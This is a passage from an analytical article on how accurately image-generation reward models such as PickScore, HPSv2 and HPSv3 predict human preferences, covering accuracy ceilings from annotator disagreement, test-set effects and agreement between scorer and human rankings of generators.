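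When annotators don't choose independently, their agreement can be higher than the ceiling. If the second annotator on a 70–30 pair copies the first 30 percent of the time and otherwise chooses independently, they agree 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.58, or 70.6 percent, of the time, while the best predictor is still right only 70 percent of the time. Copying also makes panels less useful. If two members of a panel of three always follow the third, the majority label is one person's vote, and the ceiling for a 65–35 pair stays at 65 percent.

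If the two annotators come from different populations, their agreement is no longer an upper bound on a model's accuracy. Suppose the users of an app are unanimous about every pair, and the experts hired to check them are evenly split on every pair. An expert and a user agree 50 percent of the time, but a model that has learned the users' taste can predict their choice every time.

The accuracy ceiling is higher for a model that has information about the annotator. People could split evenly between a colour image and a black-and-white one because half of them consistently prefer colour and half black and white. A model given only the images would be right half the time, but one also given each person's preference could always be right. The ceilings in this section apply to models that give everyone the same answer.

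Reward models are further limited because they give each image a single score. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer image A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. The accuracy ceiling on these three pairs is 60 percent, but any set of scores must rank at least one pair against the majority preference, so a reward model can reach at most (60 + 60 + 40) / 3, or 53.3 percent. How much this matters depends on how often such cycles occur in real image preferences.

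### Earlier ceilings in perception research and neuroscience

Researchers who study how similar two images look faced divided votes before text-to-image generators became popular. In a 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each test item. The researchers scored a model by the share of people it matched, so a model that matched four of the five got 80 percent credit on that item.

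Across six test sets, humans scored 73.9 percent and the best trained networks scored about 70 percent. On the two sets of artificial distortions, which resembled the training data, one network scored 81.4 percent and humans scored 82.6 percent. On the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, the best networks scored about 65 percent and humans scored 69.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call the human score a "human ceiling" in the main text, but their appendix gives the theoretical maximum as max(p, 1 − p) and notes that human performance is lower. They also conclude that their training set is nearly large enough for these distortions, because the network's score of 81.4 percent is close to the human score of 82.6 percent. That conclusion does not follow, because human agreement of 82.6 percent is compatible with a ceiling of up to 90.4 percent. The network could have had a good deal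 left to learn.

The human score may be too high. If the researchers put the observed share of the five votes into p² + (1 − p)², one in five comparisons is between a vote and itself. Agreement between different people on the artificial distortions would then be about 78 percent instead of 82.6, and the network's score would already be higher.

In *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024) test how well a model predicts the number of votes for each image. They object to scoring a model only by which image it picks, because this treats a near tie like a unanimous vote. A perceptual distance model gives a distance from the original image to each distorted version. They use many items with similar distances to estimate the probability that a person chooses one version, and treat the votes on each item as independent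 draws with that probability. A model that predicts four votes out of five for an image loses 20 points on the item if only three people chose it.

Hepburn and colleagues estimate the best score to expect by simulating votes from the fitted probabilities and scoring the model on those votes. LPIPS, the distance model that Zhang and colleagues trained, scored 82.0 percent on test items with real votes and 84.5 percent with simulated ones. On the training items, which have two votes each, it scored 80.3 percent with real votes and 80.1 percent with simulated ones, so the real score is slightly above what Hepburn and colleagues call a theoretical upper bound. The simulated score is what to expect if the fitted probabilities are correct, but it doesn't limit what LPIPS or another model can score on real votes.

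*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), a study of language models as substitutes for human evaluators, uses another ceiling, based on a 2014 neuroscience paper by Nili and colleagues. The study builds an imaginary participant by drawing one of the available human responses for each item. It then measures how well this participant matches everyone's combined responses, using a rank correlation for graded judgments and Cohen's kappa for categories. It repeats this 1,000 times and uses the average as an estimate of the best score a model can achieve against the combined responses.

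According to the study, these bounds are estimates, and a model may exceed them. For majority labels, a model can exceed them even without estimation error. If every item splits 70–30 and the panel is very large, the imaginary participant matches the majority on 70 percent of items, while a model that always picks the more popular answer matches it on 100 percent. The 70 percent limits only how well a model can predict one participant's answers.

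The same caution applies to the 85.0 percent in HPD v2. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is still higher than HPSv2's accuracy, but a model could score well above it if its task were to predict the averaged ranking.

### Is PickScore "superhuman"?

Kirstain and colleagues report that PickScore predicts the choices of Pick-a-Pic users with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for human experts, and call this superhuman. As argued above, a model can beat a human rate of 68.0 percent just by learning what is popular. Whether PickScore really beat the experts depends on the metric, the size of the test and the choice of experts.

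The metric gives half a point when either the prediction or the user's label is a tie, but not both. A predictor that picks one of the two images at random and never predicts a tie would score 50 percent on average. One that always predicts a tie would score exactly 56.8 percent, the published random baseline, if 68 of the 500 test labels were ties, so the baseline probably comes from a predictor of that kind. A model that scores images for beauty and ignores the prompt also scored 56.8 percent, perhaps because it did best by predicting a tie for nearly every pair.

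Under this metric, a tie is the best call whenever neither image has more than a 50 percent chance of being chosen. Suppose the user will choose the first image with probability 45 percent, the second with 35 percent and a tie with 20 percent. Naming the first image scores 0.45 + 0.10, or 0.55 points on average. Calling a tie scores 0.20 + 0.40, or 0.60. Each model calls a tie when its two predicted probabilities are close enough, and Kirstain and colleagues chose the cut-off for each model that gave the best score on 500 validation examples. The experts could also call ties, but nobody tuned how often they did so. Some of PickScore's lead could come from this tuning.

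The earlier derivation still holds with half points, because the score is the average of two yes-or-no accuracies, one for whether the user chose the first image outright and one for whether the user chose the second outright. If the user chose the first image and the prediction is a tie, the prediction is wrong on the first question and right on the second, so it gets half a point. Each question has its own vote share, so the same bounds apply to both and to their average. If experts and users had the same preferences, a human score of 68.0 percent would mean a ceiling between 68.0 and 80.0 percent. PickScore's 70.5 percent is near the bottom of that range.

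The test set has 500 examples, each with a different prompt from a different user. The standard error on an accuracy of 70 percent is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two points, and slightly less with half points. PickScore leads the experts by 2.5 points, but the standard error of that difference would be nearly three points if their errors were unrelated.

Scoring both on the same examples would reduce that error, because some pairs are easy for everyone. If no example earned half a point, the lead would reach two standard errors only if one predictor was right and the other wrong on no more than about 8 percent of the examples. That would be a remarkably close match for two predictors that are each wrong about 30 percent of the time. The published margin of ±0.142 reflects only the variation across three PickScore training runs with different random seeds. It doesn't include the sampling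 error from testing on 500 examples.

The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the users had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge this, and use "superhuman" to mean better than an annotator who is unaware of the user's context, idea and motivation. They see the experts' modest score as a reason to collect labels from real users.

Neither PickScore nor the experts had access to the user's intention, but PickScore had the advantage of training on choices by users of the same app. It could learn, for example, that they like vivid images. An expert who reported their own preference had no such information about the users' taste. The experts' 68.0 percent measures agreement between experts and users, and it could be low because the experts didn't know the users' intentions or because the two groups liked different things. Measuring how often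 two experts agree on the same pairs would help separate these explanations.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proposes a stricter way to test such claims in tasks where a correct answer exists but nobody has observed it. It uses agreement between annotators to calculate an upper bound on their average accuracy, and a model's accuracy on combined human labels to calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator. The method needs a correct answer that people can get wrong, but a Pick-a-Pic label records which image one user liked, and an expert who prefers the other image hasn't made a mistake. The closest thing to a human limit would be how often the same users repeat their choices when they see the same two images again.

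## How accurate are the reward models, and on whose choices?

To test HPSv3, Ma and colleagues compared its preference accuracy with that of seven other scorers on the test sets of four datasets. All figures are percentages, and the scorers are in order of their accuracy on HPDv3:

| Scorer | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
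| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| HPS | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The aesthetic predictor rates how good an image looks and ignores the prompt. HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, was trained on about 25,000 choices by users of the chat platform Discord. MPS, from 2024, is based on 918,000 choices by hired annotators.

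A model's accuracy varies with the test set. CLIP score matches people's choices on 65.1 percent of HPD v2 but only 48.6 percent of HPDv3, slightly worse than a coin flip. The aesthetic predictor does no better than the random baseline on Pick-a-Pic, yet it beats ImageReward on HPD v2. ImageReward scores 65.1 percent on its own test set and 58.6 percent on HPDv3. PickScore drops from 70.5 percent on Pick-a-Pic to 61.6 percent on ImageReward's test set, and HPSv2 drops from 83.3 percent on HPD v2 to 63.8 percent on Pick-a-Pic. MPS has the highest accuracy on ImageReward's test set, and HPSv3 has the highest on Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and HPDv3.

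Small differences in this table mean little, because reported accuracies vary by a point or two between papers. Wu and colleagues report 62.9 percent for PickScore on ImageReward's test, compared with 61.6 here. Xu and colleagues report 54.8 percent for CLIP score on the same test, compared with 57.1 here, perhaps because they used a different version of CLIP.

### Accuracy depends on how close the pairs are

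Of the 32 accuracies in the table, 19 are between 60 and 75 percent, six are lower and seven are higher. Six of the seven above 75 percent are on HPD v2, and every scorer does better there than on any other test set.

HPD v2 has many pairs in which one image is clearly better. Wu and colleagues report that HPSv2 is right about 75 percent of the time when both images come from the four strongest generators, and about 89 percent of the time when one of them comes from a weaker generator. The easy comparisons therefore account for much of HPSv2's overall accuracy of 83.3 percent.

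A test with only one generator gives much lower figures. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, made 500 pairs of images with Stable Diffusion XL and had annotators rate their preference from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning no preference. The average rating decided the label. After removing ties, they found these accuracies:

| Scorer | Accuracy on Stable Diffusion XL pairs (percent) |
|---|---|
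| MPS | 50.7 |
| HPSv2 | 55.6 |
| ImageReward | 56.5 |
| PickScore | 57.6 |
| VisionReward | 59.5 |

With at most 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of at least two points, so the ranking of the scorers is uncertain. But every scorer's accuracy is below 60 percent, and MPS, which is right 83.5 percent of the time on HPD v2, does no better here than guessing. The study doesn't report how often two annotators agreed on these pairs, so the low accuracies could come from closely matched images, weak scorers, or both.

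### Scorers do better on familiar kinds of choices

Comparing scorers on the same test set shows the effect of training data most clearly. HPSv3 has to be left out because its training data include pairs from all four datasets.

On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore is the most accurate at 70.5 percent, followed by HPS at 66.7 percent. Both were trained on the choices of people who use image generators. The three models trained on hired annotators' choices (ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS) score between 61.1 and 63.8 percent. On ImageReward's test, which hired annotators labeled, these three score between 65.1 and 67.5 percent, while PickScore and HPS score below 62 percent.

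These scorers also differ in their networks and training methods. Ma and colleagues removed most of those differences by training the HPSv3 network, which has 7 billion parameters, on one older dataset at a time:

| Training data | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward only | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic only | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPD v2 only | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
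| Full HPSv3 training set | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Among the three versions trained on a single dataset, the one trained on the same dataset as the test always scores highest. Its lead is 2.9 points on ImageReward's test, 6.2 on Pick-a-Pic and 1.8 on HPD v2. The lead may be largest on Pick-a-Pic because its web app's users had tastes that hired annotators did not share, or because its images and prompts were less like those in the other datasets. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since each dataset has its own people, images and prompts.

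The same advantage helps HPSv3 on HPDv3, where it leads the next best scorer, PickScore, by 11.3 points. Every source of images in that test set also supplied training images for HPSv3, except the generators CogView4 and PixArt-Σ, with 400 images each. The older scorers had to score photographs and the output of generators that were not in their training data.

In another study, most of the labels came from the researchers' own assumptions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that scorers based on CLIP and BLIP undervalue images with more detail than the prompt asks for. They took pairs from a later version of Pick-a-Pic, had a language model write a more detailed prompt for each, and used a newer generator to make a third image. They labelled the third image as better than both originals and trained their own scorer, ICT-HP,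 on the resulting triplets.

| Scorer | Pairs that people judged | New image against their preferred one | New image against their rejected one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |

Ba and colleagues report an improvement of nearly 10 percent over PickScore in average accuracy. All of that improvement comes from pairs that they ranked themselves. A scorer can get all of these pairs right by recognising images from the newer generator. On the pairs that people judged, ICT-HP is 8.4 points less accurate than PickScore. The newer images may well be better, but a perfect score on the pairs the researchers ranked doesn't show that a model can predict people's choices.

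### Does HPD v2 use individual or averaged choices?

HPSv3 is 85.4 percent accurate on HPD v2, but how good that is depends on how the labels were made. If each label is one annotator's choice, the accuracy ceiling is between 78.1 and about 86.7 percent, and HPSv3 is close to the top of that range. If the labels come from the averaged ranking of ten annotators, the ceiling could be much higher, and the comparable human figure is 85.0 percent, the rate at which one annotator agrees with that ranking.

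Wu and colleagues do not state which labels they used, but their breakdown of HPSv2's accuracy by image source shows that they used one label per pair. The test set has 400 pairs for each combination of two generators. With one label per pair, each accuracy must be a multiple of 0.25 percent, so after rounding to one decimal place it can end only in 0, 2, 3, 5 or 8. With all ten annotators' choices, each combination would have 4,000 labels, and any final digit could occur. All 36 accuracies end in one of those five digits. The nine combinations that include real photographs have 100 pairs each, and their accuracies are all whole numbers, as one label per pair would produce. Weighted by the number of pairs, the 45 figures average 83.25 percent, which matches the published overall accuracy.

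The labels almost certainly combine the opinions of all ten annotators. If each label were one annotator's choice, HPSv2 would be unlikely to score as high as it does. Annotators agree 93.1 percent of the time when they compare GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, so even a perfect model could match individual choices at most 96.4 percent of the time. HPSv2 scores 98.8 percent, or 395 pairs out of 400. One such result could be luck, but HPSv2 exceeds the corresponding limit in about 20 of the 45 combinations.

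The right human reference is therefore 85.0 percent. HPSv2 is 1.7 points below it and HPSv3 is 0.4 points above, a difference well within the sampling error of a 400-prompt test. HPSv3 is about as good as one annotator at predicting the average opinion of ten. This doesn't put it near the ceiling for labels from ten people, which could be over 99 percent if people split about 87–13 on every pair.

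The breakdown also shows that HPSv2 can improve on pairs with one image from VQGAN+CLIP and one from another generator. It is right on about 71 percent of these pairs, while two annotators agree on about 75 percent, and the accuracy ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. When the other image comes from FuseDream or VQ-Diffusion, HPSv2 scores 51.5 percent, close to guessing. VQGAN+CLIP makes an image by adjusting it until CLIP rates it as a good match for the prompt. HPSv2 is a retrained CLIP and may still overrate such images.

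### How close are the scorers to the other ceilings?

MPS scores highest on ImageReward's test, at 67.5 percent, followed by HPSv3 at 66.8. The ceiling on that test is between 65.3 and 77.7 percent, so MPS could be about 10 points below it or already at it.

The test has 6,399 comparisons from 466 prompts. If every comparison were independent, the standard error on an accuracy of 65 percent would be 0.6 percentage points. If all the comparisons from one prompt were right or wrong together, it would be 2.2 points. The true standard error is somewhere between, so the test gives only weak evidence about which of the top four scorers is best.

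Xu and colleagues took this test's labels from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. That may have made the test easier, but it doesn't seem to have raised ImageReward's accuracy by much. ImageReward matched individual annotators 65.3 percent of the time on the 40 separate prompts that the researchers used to measure agreement, compared with 65.1 percent on the main test. The margin of error on the smaller set is 3.7 points, though, so there could still be a moderate effect.

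HPSv3 scores 72.8 percent on Pick-a-Pic, within the rough ceiling range of 68.0 to 80.0 percent, which assumes that the experts had the same preferences as the users. Its lead of 2.3 points over PickScore is hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues do not explain how they treated ties when they tested HPSv3, and the treatment of ties can change a score by more than that. PickScore scores 70.5 percent when ties earn half points, but 74.8 percent on the pairs that Ba and colleagues used, each of which has a preferred and a rejected image.

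HPDv3 is the hardest to judge. Ma and colleagues say that the dataset meets a 90 percent agreement threshold, but they don't say whether they applied it to the test pairs. If they did, the labels would be very predictable, and the ceiling is probably close to 100 percent. A pair that splits the population 65–35 produces a unanimous panel of nine only about 2 percent of the time, and in over 99 percent of those cases the panel chooses the more popular image. HPSv3's 76.9 percent would then be more than 20 points below the ceiling.

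Such a low score would be odd on pairs that people find easy. HPSv2 is right at least 96 percent of the time when it compares images from GLIDE with images from either version of Stable Diffusion, where annotators agree more than 92 percent of the time. The HPDv3 test set may include close calls after all, or the scorers may make errors on photographs and images from newer generators that people don't make. The published convergence of 76.5 percent is close to HPSv3's accuracy, but it can't serve as a human reference without a formula for how it was calculated.

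Wu and colleagues also chose HPSv2's training settings by their accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, which favours HPSv2 over scorers whose developers never saw that test. The advantage is probably small, because accuracy stayed between 82.9 and 83.3 percent when they varied the learning rate from 2.0 to 7.5 millionths. Changing the number of trainable layers also made little difference, unless they trained very few layers of the image encoder. Tuning on separate data would probably have lowered HPSv2's accuracy by a few tenths of a point, much less than its 3.5-point lead over PickScore.

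### What a larger network adds

To measure how much HPSv3 gains from its larger network and how much from its new loss, Ma and colleagues trained several versions under what they describe as identical conditions:

| Starting network | Loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | Not given | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | With uncertainty | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
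| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ordinary | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | With uncertainty | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The new loss adds 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and between 0.1 and 0.7 on the other test sets. Pick-a-Pic's test set has only 500 examples, so even the 2.2-point gain could be due to chance.

The network appears to matter far more. The 7-billion-parameter version beats the CLIP-H version by 13.4 points on HPDv3, and the 2-billion-parameter version beats it by 10.6. But the CLIP-H version is suspiciously weak. It scores 63.9 percent on Pick-a-Pic, whereas PickScore, which starts from the same network, scores 70.5. It also does worse than PickScore on HPDv3, even though PickScore was not trained on any HPDv3 pairs. Training settings that suit a large language model may be poor for CLIP, and the gap would probably be smaller if the settings were chosen for each network.

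The earlier experiment with one dataset at a time supports this. When the large network learns from the same dataset as an older scorer, it gains almost nothing on that dataset's own test:

| Training data | Older scorer | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | ImageReward | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| HPD v2 | HPSv2 | 83.3 | 82.3 |

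One possible reason is that both kinds of network learned about as much as they could from the older datasets. Another is that the older scorers had already reached the ceiling on these tests, though that can't explain the result on HPD v2, where the full HPSv3 gets 85.4 percent.

The larger network helps with unfamiliar images in one case. When trained only on ImageReward's data, it scores 80.5 percent on HPD v2, compared with 74.0 percent for ImageReward. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic performs about the same as PickScore on every test set, and the version trained on HPD v2 scores 3.1 points lower than HPSv2 on ImageReward's test.

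On HPDv3, good results seem to require both a large network and the full training set. The large network scores 66.6 percent when trained only on HPD v2, and the 2-billion-parameter network scores 66.3 percent when trained on the full set. The large network trained on the full set scores 76.9 percent.

Experiments with ImageReward suggest smaller gains. Xu and colleagues found that BLIP was 2.2 points more accurate than CLIP when they trained each on their full set of about 8,000 prompts. Increasing BLIP's training data from 1,000 to 8,000 prompts raised its accuracy from 63.1 to 65.1 percent.

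### General models as judges

A general vision-language model can also choose between two images without training on preference data. In the tests for VisionReward, GPT-4o chose correctly on 77.5 percent of HPD v2 and a Gemini model from the same period on 60.7 percent. GPT-4o beat ImageReward but not PickScore, HPSv2 or MPS. Both are older models, so these results are a poor guide to current ones.

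VisionReward adapts a vision-language model to answer 61 yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether the details are refined. It adds up the answers, with a weight for each question. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to 44,000 human choices, 24,000 of them from HPD v2. VisionReward's accuracy on HPD v2 is 81.7 percent, below the 85.0 percent human reference and slightly below HPSv2's. The annotators who answered VisionReward's questions were consistent 89.3 percent of the time, but this measures how well people agree about features of a single image, so it can't be compared with accuracy on pairs.

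In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They showed Gemini each pair of images twice, with the order swapped, and gave it written criteria covering faithfulness to the prompt, rendered text and image quality. To check its judgments, they collected 1,899 human votes on comparisons between their own version and six alternatives. People preferred the researchers' version in all six comparisons, by margins from 55.9 to 95.5 percent, and so did Gemini.

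This is useful evidence that Gemini can tell which generator people prefer, but it is little evidence of how well Gemini predicts their choices on individual pairs. Suppose people prefer generator A's image on 60 percent of prompts, and a judge also picks A on 60 percent of prompts, but chooses those prompts at random. The judge identifies the right generator but matches people's choices on only 52 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

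Ban and colleagues also report 93.0 percent accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash and 91.9 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, on 1,810 yes-or-no questions about whether 100 images matched their prompts. One person supplied all the correct answers, so these figures can't be compared with a rate of human agreement. People can usually check the answers to such questions by looking at the image, but a model that answers them well could still be poor at predicting which of two faithful images people will prefer.

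## When do the scores rank the same generators differently?

Xu and colleagues compared six generators on 100 prompts from real users, with ten images per generator for each prompt. The researchers picked the best of each generator's ten images and ranked the six picks. For ImageReward and CLIP score, they instead averaged the scores of all 1,000 images from each generator.

The last two columns below show rankings on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. One ranking uses ImageReward, and the other uses Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, regardless of the prompts.

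| Generator | Human wins | Human rank | CLIP score | ImageReward | ImageReward, MS-COCO | FID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 463 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 390 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView2 | 74 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

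CLIP score ranks Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while humans rank it fourth. ImageReward matches the human ranking on the user prompts, but on MS-COCO it ranks DALL·E 2 first instead of third and Openjourney third instead of first.

Spearman's rank correlation condenses such a comparison into one number. If d is the difference between a generator's two ranks and n is the number of generators:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

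The rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. For CLIP score, the squared differences in rank add up to 14, which gives a correlation of 0.60. ImageReward gets 1.00 on the user prompts and 0.77 on MS-COCO, and FID gets 0.09.

The correlation of 0.60 is weak evidence that CLIP score follows human preferences, because a random order of six generators would do at least as well about 12 percent of the time. The correlation also falls to 0.30 without CogView2, which was so poor that every method ranked it last.

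ImageReward's two rankings of the generators need not contradict each other. The researchers judged only images made from user prompts, so DALL·E 2 may be the best of the six at illustrating plain captions. The MS-COCO images also had a lower resolution, and the researchers tuned how strongly most of the generators followed the prompt. The 0.77 comes from comparing scores on one set of images with human rankings of another.

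### Conflicts over newer generators

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, ranked several groups of generators with CLIP score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and MPS, but not PickScore. They did not develop any of these scorers. Their own metric, cFreD, compares generated images with reference images and takes the prompts into account.

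One group has four generators from the Parti Prompts Arena, a website where visitors chose between two images made from the same prompt:

| Generator | Human win rate (percent) | CLIP score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 69.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kandinsky 2 | 46.1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Würstchen | 42.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Karlo | 29.2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

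ImageReward and HPSv2 both match the human order. CLIP score puts the visitors' least favourite generator first, and MPS puts their favourite last. The correlation between the MPS scores and the human win rates is about −0.81. Koo and colleagues report squared correlations, which removes the minus sign, so their value of 0.65 for MPS looks like moderate agreement.

The same problem affects their results on the HPD v2 test set, where CLIP score has a squared correlation of 0.63 but an actual correlation of about −0.80. It orders only seven of the 45 pairs of sources as people do. This is probably an error, though it would otherwise be the most extreme conflict of all. CLIP score picks the preferred image in 65.1 percent of the individual pairs in that test set, which would be unlikely if it ranked the generators almost backwards. Its values there are also about half as large as on the other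 prompts. The row labels look wrong too, since they give GLIDE the highest human win rate, while Wu and colleagues found it to be the weakest generator.

For a more current comparison, Koo and colleagues made images from 1,000 MS-COCO captions with nine generators that also appear on a public arena leaderboard. These are the leaderboard's top three of the nine, with each scorer's rank for them:

| Generator | Arena Elo | Human rank | CLIP score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | MPS |
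|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1083 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 1073 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1069 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

CLIP score ranks the human favourite last of the nine generators. The three reward models rank it second or third, but the Turbo version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 sixth or seventh.

A 14-point Elo lead, the gap between first and third place here, corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52 percent, so people barely distinguish these three generators. The rankings differ more on the Turbo version. HPSv2 places six generators above it, at least four of which have an Elo of 997 or less. The arena ratings imply that people would prefer the Turbo version to each of those four at least 61 percent of the time.

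But the arena's voters saw images made from their own prompts, while the scores were computed on images made from photograph captions. The Turbo version may do worse on captions. The comparison shows that CLIP score and the reward models disagree about the same images, but it is weaker evidence about which is right.

*IMAGINE-E* has human ratings and automatic scores for the same task. *IMAGINE-E* (2025) compares six generators on photographic prompts, many of which contain technical terms:

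| Generator | Human score | CLIP score | HPSv2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 9.38 | 28.49 | 0.28 | 7.29 |
| Midjourney | 8.68 | 30.70 | 0.29 | 8.61 |
| Jimeng | 7.56 | 29.93 | 0.30 | 6.66 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 7.08 | 28.88 | 0.30 | 7.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.87 | 29.56 | 0.30 | 7.01 |
| DALL·E 3 | 5.90 | 29.31 | 0.28 | 6.87 |

CLIP score again ranks FLUX.1 last, although people ranked it first. HPSv2 gives FLUX.1 the same rounded score as DALL·E 3, which people liked least. The accompanying text describes CLIP score as relatively consistent with the human ratings, but the rank correlation between the two is −0.03. Leaving out FLUX.1 alone raises the correlation to 0.70.

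### People's rankings change with the question

Human rankings can also conflict with each other. In *LMM4LMM* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), 16 annotators rated 50,400 images from 24 generators, once for visual quality and once for how well the image matched its prompt. Kandinsky-3 did well on visual quality and poorly on matching the prompt, while NOVA did the reverse. A scorer can't agree with both rankings, so its correlation with humans depends on what the humans were judging.

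Ban and colleagues found a similar conflict among eleven recent commercial systems. They used a language model to write about 30 yes-or-no questions for each of 310 long, demanding prompts, and had Gemini 3 Flash answer them for each image. They then compared the share of requirements each system met with its place in a public arena. Recraft-v4 met 78.7 percent, the fourth-highest share of the eleven, but ranked only 29th in the arena. Hunyuan-image-3.0 came tenth with 60.9 percent but ranked 15th in the arena. Based on their arena ratings, people would choose Hunyuan's image over Recraft's about 56 percent of the time.

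Ban and colleagues suggest that people sometimes care more about how an image looks than whether it follows every detail of the prompt. Prompt difficulty could also explain part of the conflict, because the 310 prompts are much harder than the average arena prompt. The two rankings still have a rank correlation of about 0.65 over the eleven systems.

A ranking can also change with the subject matter, even when the scorer stays the same. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to score eleven generators on 1,000 prompts in each of twelve categories. Kolors has the highest overall average, 10.55, ahead of FLUX.1-dev with 10.43. But Kolors leads in only six categories, including characters, animals and food. FLUX.1-dev leads in architecture, transportation, products and science, and Infinity leads in natural scenery and in the category for everything else. A benchmark with more product prompts and fewer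 animal prompts could put FLUX.1-dev first.

### How closely do the scorers follow human rankings?

Three of the groups that built reward models tested how well several scorers rank generators:

| Scorer | Xu and colleagues, 6 generators | Kirstain and colleagues, 45 systems | Ma and colleagues, HPDv3 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.60 | 0.313 | 0.30 |
| Aesthetic predictor | | | 0.76 |
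| ImageReward | 1.00 | 0.492 | 0.77 |
| HPS | | 0.670 | |
| PickScore | | 0.790 | 0.81 |
| HPSv2 | | | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | | | 0.94 |

Each group's scorer comes first in that group's test. ImageReward, which matched the human order perfectly in the first test, has a correlation below 0.5 in the second.

A group's test tends to resemble the data that trained its scorer, so the scorer can do well there without anyone manipulating the results. Xu and colleagues judged the six generators by the same rules they gave their annotators. The 45 systems come from the web app that also supplied PickScore's training data. Seven of the eleven generators in the HPDv3 benchmark supplied training images for HPSv3. But a developer choosing a scorer for a new generator can't assume it will do as well as it did in its creators' test. Koo and colleagues' metric, cFreD, also came first on HPD v2, but ImageReward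 and HPSv2 beat it on the Parti prompts.

Kirstain and colleagues ran the test with the most systems. They computed an Elo rating for each system from about 14,000 choices by app users, then repeated the calculation with each scorer's choices in place of the users'. Elo ratings depend slightly on the order of the comparisons, so they shuffled the order 50 times and averaged the correlations between the users' ratings and each scorer's. PickScore's average was 0.790, with a published margin of ±0.054. That margin reflects only the shuffling, not how much the result would change with other users, prompts or generators.

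The 45 systems also come from only four generators, run at different guidance scales. The guidance scale controls how strongly a generator follows its prompt. People usually prefer images made with more guidance, up to a point. A scorer that follows the same pattern will therefore put many of the 45 systems in the right order, even if it is poor at comparing the four generators.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers ran three generators at three guidance scales each on 100 MS-COCO captions and had human experts rank the results. PickScore's correlation with the experts was 0.917 and FID's was −0.900. A reversed FID, which would score images higher for looking less like real photographs, would therefore match the experts almost as well as PickScore does. Kirstain and colleagues think FID's negative correlation comes from the guidance scale, since more guidance makes images more vivid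 but less like the photographs. Much of PickScore's positive correlation may also come from the guidance scale.

### What can ten generators settle?

The HPDv3 benchmark has eleven generators, but the comparison with human rankings seems to include only ten. Ma and colleagues also report Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs of generators:

Kendall correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

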